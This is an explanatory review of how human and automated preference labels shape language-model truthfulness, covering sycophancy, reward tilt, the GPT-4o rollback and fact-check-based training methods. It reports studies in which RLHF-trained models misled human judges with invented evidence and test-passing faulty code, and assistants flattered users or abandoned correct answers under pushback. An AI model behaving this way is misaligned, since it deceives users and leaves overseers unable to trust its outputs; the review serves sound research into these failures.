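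A model that answers only when it is more certain makes fewer errors, but it also answers fewer questions. Liu tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by letting a model answer only the half on which its token-level uncertainty was lowest. Accuracy rose from 84.4% on all the problems to 93.2% on that half. Out of 100 problems, the model would give about 3 wrong answers instead of 16, but only 47 right answers instead of 84, so it would withhold roughly three right answers for every wrong one.

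OpenAI's TruthfulQA results show a better trade-off between avoiding false answers and giving informative ones, but only for one version of the model. When the researchers told the plain RLHF model to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, its false answers fell from 24.5% to 5.6%, and its true, informative answers fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. With the same instruction, InstructGPT's false answers rose from 28.8% to 39.0%, and its true, informative answers fell from 68.9% to 31.5%.

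## When do human raters prefer false answers?

A rater may choose a false answer because its claims are hard to check, its confident wording makes it seem true, or it agrees with the user. These choices look alike in the training data, but they need different remedies. A search engine helps a rater who doesn't know a date, but it won't stop a rater from favouring an answer that agrees with the user.

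### Claims that raters can't check

Raters give factual errors less weight than faults they can see at a glance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, while others scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5. People wrote some of the texts, and four language models wrote the rest. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

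Raters sometimes have good reason to give accuracy little weight, since a guide with one wrong detail can be more useful than no guide. But they also fail to recognise falsehoods. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. A model wrote one reply explaining the mistake and another arguing persuasively for it, the second chosen from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers without internet access then compared each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers were not the users in these conversations, so the experiment mainly tests whether people can spot a persuasive falsehood, not whether they like being agreed with.

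The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar errors, preferring the persuasive falsehood to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the falsehood 45% of the time. The researchers had ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, so a lack of knowledge may explain part of the 45%.

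Reinforcement learning can exploit errors that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, applied ordinary RLHF to reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The trained models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The models learned to defend wrong reading answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty code that passed the tests people tried. Raters with more time would presumably catch more of these errors, but developers need many thousands of comparisons and can't spend hours on each.

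GopherCite and Sparrow made checking faster by showing raters the passage cited for a claim. This works only if raters read the passage. Users in Search Arena were free to ignore the sources, and they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

AI can also help raters find faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

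Debate, which WebGPT's and GopherCite's developers had proposed, has also done well in tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The models could quote the text, and software showed the judges which quotations were genuine, so some of the improvement probably came from the evidence rather than the arguments.

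Developers can also collect more votes on each pair, but this helps only when raters are usually right. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing the true reply, the majority chooses it 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority chooses it only 41% of the time, less often than a single rater would.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving models instructions that the crowdworkers couldn't see. Some models were told to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and others to be cautious and uncertain. One model gave a brisk recipe for sloe gin when told to be assertive. When told to be cautious, it answered the same question by saying that it didn't know much about sloe gin and suggesting asking a friend.

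Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 replies. A change of tone could also change the real number of errors, so the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 for each type of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive replies. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in replies with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer, so the crowdworkers were penalising more accurate replies for sounding unsure. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

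The researchers were checking their own hypothesis, so their labels aren't a neutral standard. They also excluded refusals from this comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

More assertive replies got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may arise because better replies seem more assertive. Some evidence also suggests that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that RLHF was the cause.

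Asking raters separately about accuracy solves only part of the problem. It keeps them from excusing a factual error because they like the style, and raters in the Sparrow study agreed more when the questions were specific. But the crowdworkers in the tone experiment answered a yes-or-no question about factual errors, and confident wording still misled them.

Crowdworkers' general impression of a reply also affected how they rated its factuality. As an attention check in the earlier experiment, the researchers sometimes showed them a text written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

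Expert raters should do better, though the evidence is indirect. When the researchers carefully checked answers themselves, they found factual errors that the crowdworkers had missed. Similarly, most crowdworkers had passed many LaMDA conversations that Google's trust and safety specialists considered unsafe. Neither study trained a model on the experts' choices, so it is unclear how much more truthful such a model would be.

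Conversational style also misleads ordinary users. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the information could make people more sceptical. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made users agree more often with incorrect answers. Some users always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Both studies tested users, not paid raters, so they don't measure errors in training labels. They are relevant to training mainly when developers use users' thumbs-up clicks as feedback.

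### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after the same challenge. Even tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to have written it.

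To find out whether human choices could have encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the model

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply $B$ does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature affects the choice when the other features stay the same.

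Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

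However, agreeing is the right response when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore accounted for whether the user's claim was valid, using three preference datasets, including Anthropic's. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards false agreement seems confined to certain subjects and kinds of claim, and it also depends on how raters work.

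Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because people tend to favour replies that match their own beliefs. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages. Having someone else rate the replies would be an easy remedy, but the conjecture is still untested.

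### How training enlarges a small bias

A small bias in the labels can produce a large change in the model. Shapira and colleagues explain this through what they call reward tilt. For a prompt $x$ in which the user states a false belief, the average tilt is

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid y \text{ agrees}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid y \text{ corrects}\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and the averages are over replies from the model before reinforcement learning. If $\Delta(x)$ is above zero, the reward model scores agreement higher than correction on average.

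Suppose raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one and choose agreement 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between the two rewards is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Suppose also that all agreeing replies get the same reward, and so do all correcting replies. If the model agrees with the user with probability $p$ before training and $p'$ afterwards, the formula for the optimal model gives

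$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

A smaller drift penalty $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The model in the table initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. The last column shows the results if raters have an equally small preference for correction.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Agreement after training if raters choose it 55% of the time | Agreement after training if raters choose it 45% of the time |
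|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.4% |

As the penalty weakens, the same sharpening that makes models overconfident turns raters' 55–45 preference for agreement into a model that almost always agrees with the user. The effect is smallest when the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing replies to reinforce.

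Rewards also vary within each group, which makes real cases harder to predict. Under strong optimisation, a few replies with exceptionally high rewards can matter more than the average tilt. The average tilt can also be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the bad replies' very low rewards bring the average tilt down to about −0.09.

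To measure tilt in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a suggested answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that focused on factual accuracy, then scored the replies with public reward models trained on human preferences. About 30% to 40% of prompts had a positive tilt. The share was similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

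Some of the measured preference for agreeing replies may come from style, because the model wrote the two sets of replies under different instructions. The agreeing replies may have sounded more encouraging, for example. Agreement also isn't always a factual error in this test, since one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The researchers also didn't test the larger, private reward models that leading developers use.

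The tilt did predict how reranking affected a separate model. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger samples, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. A version of this model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point across the full set of prompts.

### When preference training reduces sycophancy

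About 30% to 40% of prompts had a positive tilt, so the reward models scored correction higher on most of the others. Sharma and colleagues had also found that optimisation can either increase or reduce sycophancy. They used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. This made the selected replies less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user or repeat a user's mistake.

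By contrast, reinforcement learning during Claude 2's own training made Claude 2 give biased feedback on users' work and repeat their mistakes more often. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so pre-training or SFT must have contributed too. If the reward model had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it.

Using a reward model to select replies can reduce sycophancy but still miss many truthful replies. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful replies above sycophantic ones would have done so about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the sample contained a truthful reply that the reward model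 did not choose.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

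The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and that this probably made the problem worse.

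Adding a click-based reward can make the combined reward favour agreement over correction. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward favours correction by 0.2 points and the click-based reward favours agreement by 0.6. If the click-based reward gets 20% of the total weight, the combined reward still favours correction, by 0.04 points. At 30%, it favours agreement by 0.04 points, and reinforcement learning can then enlarge the difference.

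OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test of the click-based reward alone. The episode supports the idea that user approval can encourage sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the clicks.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A trial that measures whether people like the replies is unlikely to reveal flattery as a fault. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to testers' concerns,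 even when the numbers looked good.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can sometimes improve a biased reward model without collecting new ratings. Sharma and colleagues placed a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. Claude 2's reward model then scored the replies as usual. The replies it scored highest were consistently less sycophantic than those it scored highest without the exchange, so it could identify some truthful replies that it had previously scored too low.

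Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the numerical case above, a penalty of 0.20 cancels the tilt exactly, so the model still agrees 20% of the time after training. More generally, the penalty for a prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over correcting replies. The researchers prove that this stops sycophancy from rising while otherwise changing the result of RLHF as little as possible. It doesn't remove sycophancy that was there before training.

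They didn't test this exact penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy when reranking replies. Deciding when to apply the penalty is harder, because the software has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the reply agrees, even if the user's belief is only implied by a question. If it makes systematic mistakes, reinforcement learning may exploit them. A penalty on all agreement would be easier to apply, but it would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

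Replacing human ratings with a model's own outputs doesn't reliably reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods, which train a model to give similar outputs across different samples or versions of a prompt, largely without human labels. They first fine-tuned models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. Some of these models then confirmed incorrect answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often made it worse.

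## Can fact checks improve the preference data?

Developers can correct preference labels before training starts, instead of adjusting the reward afterwards. This changes how people or software decide which reply or sentence counts as better, but leaves the training algorithm almost the same. Four methods published between 2023 and 2026 do this, and each lowered the measured error rate of at least some models. In three of the four, software checks the facts in the training replies instead of people.

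### Marking errors sentence by sentence

An ordinary reward model gives a long answer a single score, so if one sentence is false, the score doesn't show which one. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) paid workers to mark irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases in each answer, along with facts that a set of Wikipedia passages contradicted or didn't mention. The workers also noted any information the answer had left out. Because they checked facts only against these passages, the method trains groundedness more directly than truth.

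The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. During reinforcement learning with PPO, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j} w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T^k_j]\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $k$ is the type of error, $w_k$ is its weight and $j$ numbers the segments of the reply. $T^k_j$ is the last token of segment $j$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. For factual errors, each segment is a sentence, $R_k$ is +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it finds one, and the weight is 0.5. If the reward model finds an error only in the third sentence of a four-sentence answer, the answer earns +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 at the ends of its sentences. With one score per reply, the whole reward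 arrives at the last token, and the algorithm needs many samples to identify which sentence lowered it.

These rewards add up, so they can favour long answers. Ten sentences with three errors earn 2.0, more than the 1.5 for three correct sentences. The reward for relevance limits this effect. When the researchers removed it, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the model copied large parts of the passages.

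A separate experiment on toxic language shows the benefit of a denser reward more clearly. One version of GPT-2 received a single score for the whole text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. Another received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single score, apart from a constant, so the two versions differ mainly in when the reward arrives. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the most toxic one. This averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

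For question answering, the researchers first fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by current standards, on 1,000 human-written answers. Their factual reward model flagged 25.1% of the resulting model's sentences, compared with 21.9% after ordinary RLHF and 18.4% after fine-grained RLHF. This comparison favours fine-grained RLHF, which optimised for the same reward model, but workers who checked 200 answers ranked the three systems in the same order. Workers also judged which answer was better overall, choosing the fine-grained model's in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. With 200 answers, that difference could easily be due to chance.

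Longer answers were better grounded in this experiment because they quoted more of the passages. When the researchers changed the weight on relevance, 76% of sentences passed the factual check in the version with the shortest answers, compared with 86% in the version with the longest. A model that answers from memory has no passages to quote, so each extra sentence adds a risk of error.

### Ranking replies by their claims

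Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built preference data without human labellers. They sampled several replies to each prompt, scored each one for truthfulness, and marked the higher-scoring reply in every pair as preferred, then trained on the pairs with DPO. The training set covered 296 well-known people, with ten biographies each, and 900 questions about medical conditions, with six answers each. Each person's ten biographies make 45 pairs, so there were up to 13,320 biography pairs.

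Replies were scored in two ways. The first is an automated FActScore, the share of a reply's claims that Wikipedia supports. The second uses no reference text and relies on the model's consistency. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and the pre-trained Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. Software groups matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The reply's score is the average of its claims' scores.

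The questions need to be specific. If a biography mentions that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, the question should be "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If it were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", half the answers might be "cello" and half "basketball", and the model's confidence would look low even if it had learned the fact.

Consistency labels have two weaknesses. A misconception that the model repeats every time gets a perfect score. The method as described also doesn't require the largest group of answers to match the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim scores 0.95. The method measures whether the model knows about the subject of a claim, which is only a rough guide to whether the claim is true. Sampling from a pre-trained model was sensible, because agreement between answers is weaker evidence of knowledge after preference training.

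The table shows the average number of facts per biography for Llama-2 7B.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Error rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat (Meta's RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.2 |
| DPO with Wikipedia labels | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| DPO with consistency labels | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4 |

Training on Wikipedia labels cut the error rate by 58% compared with Llama-2-Chat, though the model also gave about two fewer correct facts. Compared with the SFT model, it gave more correct facts and fewer than half as many incorrect ones. Training on consistency labels removed about as many errors but also lost some correct facts. On medical questions, training on Wikipedia labels cut the error rate by 40%, from 36.4% for Llama-2-Chat to 21.7%.

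The gains were smaller when the researchers applied the method to Llama-2-Chat, which is closer to what a developer of a dialogue model would do. Training with Wikipedia labels reduced incorrect facts per biography from 6.4 to 4.1 and slightly increased correct facts. On medical questions, incorrect facts per answer fell only from 5.5 to 5.3.

Tian and colleagues didn't test general helpfulness, but they found a change in style. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama-1 less conversational than its SFT version on 31 of 40 prompts, and some biographies listed accurate facts in an unnatural order.

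### Training on the model's own answers

*FLAME* (2024), by Lin, Gao and colleagues, reports that training a model on more accurate replies can make it less accurate. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies in which 39.1% of the facts were correct, or 55.4% when it was given retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on each set of biographies and tested both without retrieval. The version trained on the model's own unaided biographies scored 37.9%, and the version trained on the more accurate ones scored 35.7%.

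The result was much worse with DPO, where accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred replies came from the model with retrieval and the rejected ones from the model alone. Accuracy rose to 41.6% when both replies came from the model alone and FActScore chose the preferred one. A likely explanation is that the retrieved passages contained facts the model didn't know. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), fine-tuning on facts that a model knew poorly made it give wrong answers even to questions it could otherwise get right, which supports this explanation.

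FLAME applies this finding to general training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. A model sorts the prompts into those that need factual answers, such as a request for a history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For SFT, the researchers kept human-written replies to 2,187 non-factual prompts and used the pre-trained model's own answers for 1,013 factual ones. For DPO, they combined about 18,600 ordinary preference pairs that the model itself had judged with 4,211 pairs ranked by an automatic fact-checker. They discarded a factuality pair if its two replies differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

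The win rate in the table is the share of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred a model's reply to the one from the ordinary model in the first row.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Error rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 57.7 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on factuality pairs only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 52.9 | 40.8 |
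| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 52.1 | 51.2 |

Factuality pairs alone made the model less helpful and its biographies less detailed. FLAME avoided both problems and reduced the error rate by 5.6 percentage points, or about 10%. Replacing the SFT answers accounted for 4 of those points. On two broader sets of factual prompts, the error rate fell by 7.1 and 6.0 points, and the factuality pairs contributed more than the new SFT answers did.

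More than half the facts in FLAME's biographies were still wrong. The pre-trained model, given five example biographies in its prompt, had an error rate of 46.9%. This was lower than the rate for any fine-tuned version, though the pre-trained model wrote far fewer facts. FLAME reduced the loss of accuracy caused by ordinary training but didn't eliminate it.

### Flipping mislabelled pairs

Tian's and Lin's teams created new pairs. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, corrected existing ones. Their method, F-DPO, gives each reply a label $h$, which is 0 if the reply is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference between the loser's label and the winner's is

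$$\Delta h = h_l-h_w.$$

If $\Delta h$ is −1, the preferred reply is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, so the software swaps them. After swapping, $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the rejected reply is hallucinated and 0 when the two labels match. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big],\qquad m=\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l).$$

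The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the same as in ordinary DPO. The only new term is $\lambda\,\Delta h$, which requires the model to favour the factual reply by a wider margin. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100. Where the labels match, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

The F-DPO paper gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A rater prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to a plain "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would make the Sydney reply more probable. In F-DPO, the labels are $h_w=1$ and $h_l=0$, so $\Delta h=-1$ and F-DPO swaps the replies. Canberra becomes the winner, and $\Delta h$ becomes $1$.

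The paper doesn't state $\beta$, so the table uses 0.1, a common choice. The value of $\sigma(-\beta(m-\lambda\Delta h))$ determines how strongly the pair changes the model at each update.

| | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped labels | F-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reply that training favours | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Loss at the start ($m=0$) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10.0 |
| Strength of push at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
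| Strength of push when $m$ reaches 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

At the start, the loss is more than 14 times higher, but the push is only twice as strong. The larger effect comes later, because ordinary DPO pushes less once the model clearly favours the winner, whereas F-DPO keeps pushing until $m$ approaches 100. Reaching that point would require the odds of Canberra over Sydney to grow by a factor of about $10^{43}$, so in practice the push hardly weakens. This sustained push may explain why values of $\lambda$ above 100 brought little further benefit. It also removes much of DPO's restraint on how far the model drifts, at least for these pairs.

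The researchers started from about 80,000 pairs in Skywork, a public collection labelled by people and models. GPT-4o-mini added the factuality labels, and a language model produced extra hallucinated replies by inserting two or three errors into correct ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs. In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini also scored each reply from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of replies that scored below 5. The first three columns of results come from held-out Skywork prompts, and the last two from AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts.

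| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
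| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. On Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO gave a rate of 8.0%. Swapping labels alone lowered this to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%. The margin can work without swapping because a mislabelled pair then has $\Delta h=-1$, which makes its loss almost zero, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

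The gains mostly disappear on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B improved most on the Skywork prompts, but its rate on AlpacaEval rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, or from about 14 replies to 24. Helpfulness also improved for all seven models on Skywork but changed little on AlpacaEval, where Qwen3-8B's score fell from 8.2 to 8.0. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report the length of the replies.

### How much human work remains

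Wu's workers took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare four answers in pairs, and each task cost $1.65. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. At six minutes and $1.65 each, marking the 3,353 answers used for training and development took roughly 335 hours and cost about $5,500. The error labels were also more consistent than preferences, with two workers agreeing 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error.

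Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography. Checking the 2,960 training biographies in Tian and colleagues' study by hand would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000, but the study used software instead.

| Method | What people did for training | What software did |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained RLHF | Marked errors and wrote the SFT answers | Learned to predict the marks |
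| Tian and colleagues | Provided no labels | Extracted claims, checked them and ranked replies |
| FLAME | Wrote example replies in an existing dataset | Judged both helpfulness and facts |
| F-DPO | Supplied some of the original preferences | Labelled facts and overruled preferences |

Only fine-grained RLHF still relies on human judgement of facts. The other methods use preference algorithms, but the preferred reply is the one in which a program found fewer errors. People still contribute indirectly, because they wrote most of Wikipedia and helped check the automatic graders.

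### Errors in the checker

When fact checks determine the preference data, the checker's mistakes become training labels. Lin and colleagues ranked replies by the number of errors their fact-checker found and compared this with the ranking from human annotations. The rank correlation was 0.34, so the checker ordered about 67% of pairs the same way people did, ignoring ties. It also marked "Of course." as a false claim. The researchers tried to fix this by checking only sentences that a classifier labeled as factual claims, but the model they then trained was less accurate, probably because the classifier also made mistakes.

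F-DPO is especially vulnerable to such errors because it gives extra weight to any pair whose labels differ. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 10% of true replies, independently. It will then flag exactly one reply in 18% of pairs where both are true. The wrong flag will reverse the rater's choice in half of these pairs, and F-DPO will give all of them the full extra weight.

The larger concern is that a checker may measure something other than truth. When GPT-4o-mini labelled F-DPO's training data, it was instructed to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable replies as hallucinated. Under a strict reading, even the one-word answer "Canberra" could count as hallucinated. As a grader, GPT-4o-mini also confused accuracy with safety. It gave a factuality score of 1 to a reply that went along with a request for help breaking an agency's encryption, because the reply promoted illegal actions. The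 F-DPO model mostly declined the request and scored 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore reflect more cautious or more complete replies rather than more accurate ones. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human judgements on a sample of replies.

Tian and colleagues ran a better check by asking people to count errors in Llama-1's replies before and after training. On biographies, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% by the human count and from 67% to 92% by FActScore, so the two measures showed almost the same gain. On medical questions, the gain was 18 percentage points by the human count and 27 by FActScore. Accuracy did improve in both cases, but FActScore overstated the medical gain by about half.

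Checkers can also learn from corrected labels. *EAVer* (2026) trains a fact-checking model on 794 pairs that differ only in the verdict. In 405 pairs, the correction changes a wrong "supported" to "unsupported", and in the other 389 it does the reverse, so the checker can't do well by rejecting everything. Most pairs of dialogue replies, however, also differ in length, style and subject matter, and a model may learn from any of these differences.

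### True sentences in rejected replies

A reply-level label treats every sentence alike, even when the checker is right. If the preferred reply has eight true sentences and two false ones, DPO makes all ten more probable. It also makes the true sentences in the rejected reply less probable. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker to label each sentence, then ignores false sentences in preferred replies and true ones in rejected replies during training. On questions about topics absent from training, the share of correct sentences from Llama 3.1 8B was 49.2% before training, 68.4% after ordinary DPO on factuality pairs and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The method brings some of fine-grained RLHF's precision to DPO without human annotation, though the same checker provided both the labels and these scores.

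### Pairs that go stale

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. As the model changes, it stops making some of the errors in those pairs and starts making errors the pairs don't cover. Fine-grained RLHF generates new replies throughout training, but its reward models were trained on the SFT model's mistakes and may miss new kinds. Online factuality rewards avoid fixed pairs by checking new replies during training.

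In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the source of the pairs greatly affected Llama's score. With pairs from another model, InternLM2, Llama reached only 59.4% instead of 77.5%. When the preferred replies came from Llama with a reference document and the rejected ones from Llama without it, the score fell to 39.4%, below the starting point. This repeats FLAME's finding on a newer model. These experiments compare different sources, not old and new pairs from the same model, so they are only indirect evidence about staleness. Fresh pairs aren't always better. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), a model at an early stage of preference training can gain more from varied replies by other models, while its own replies become more useful later.

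### Biographies and shorter answers

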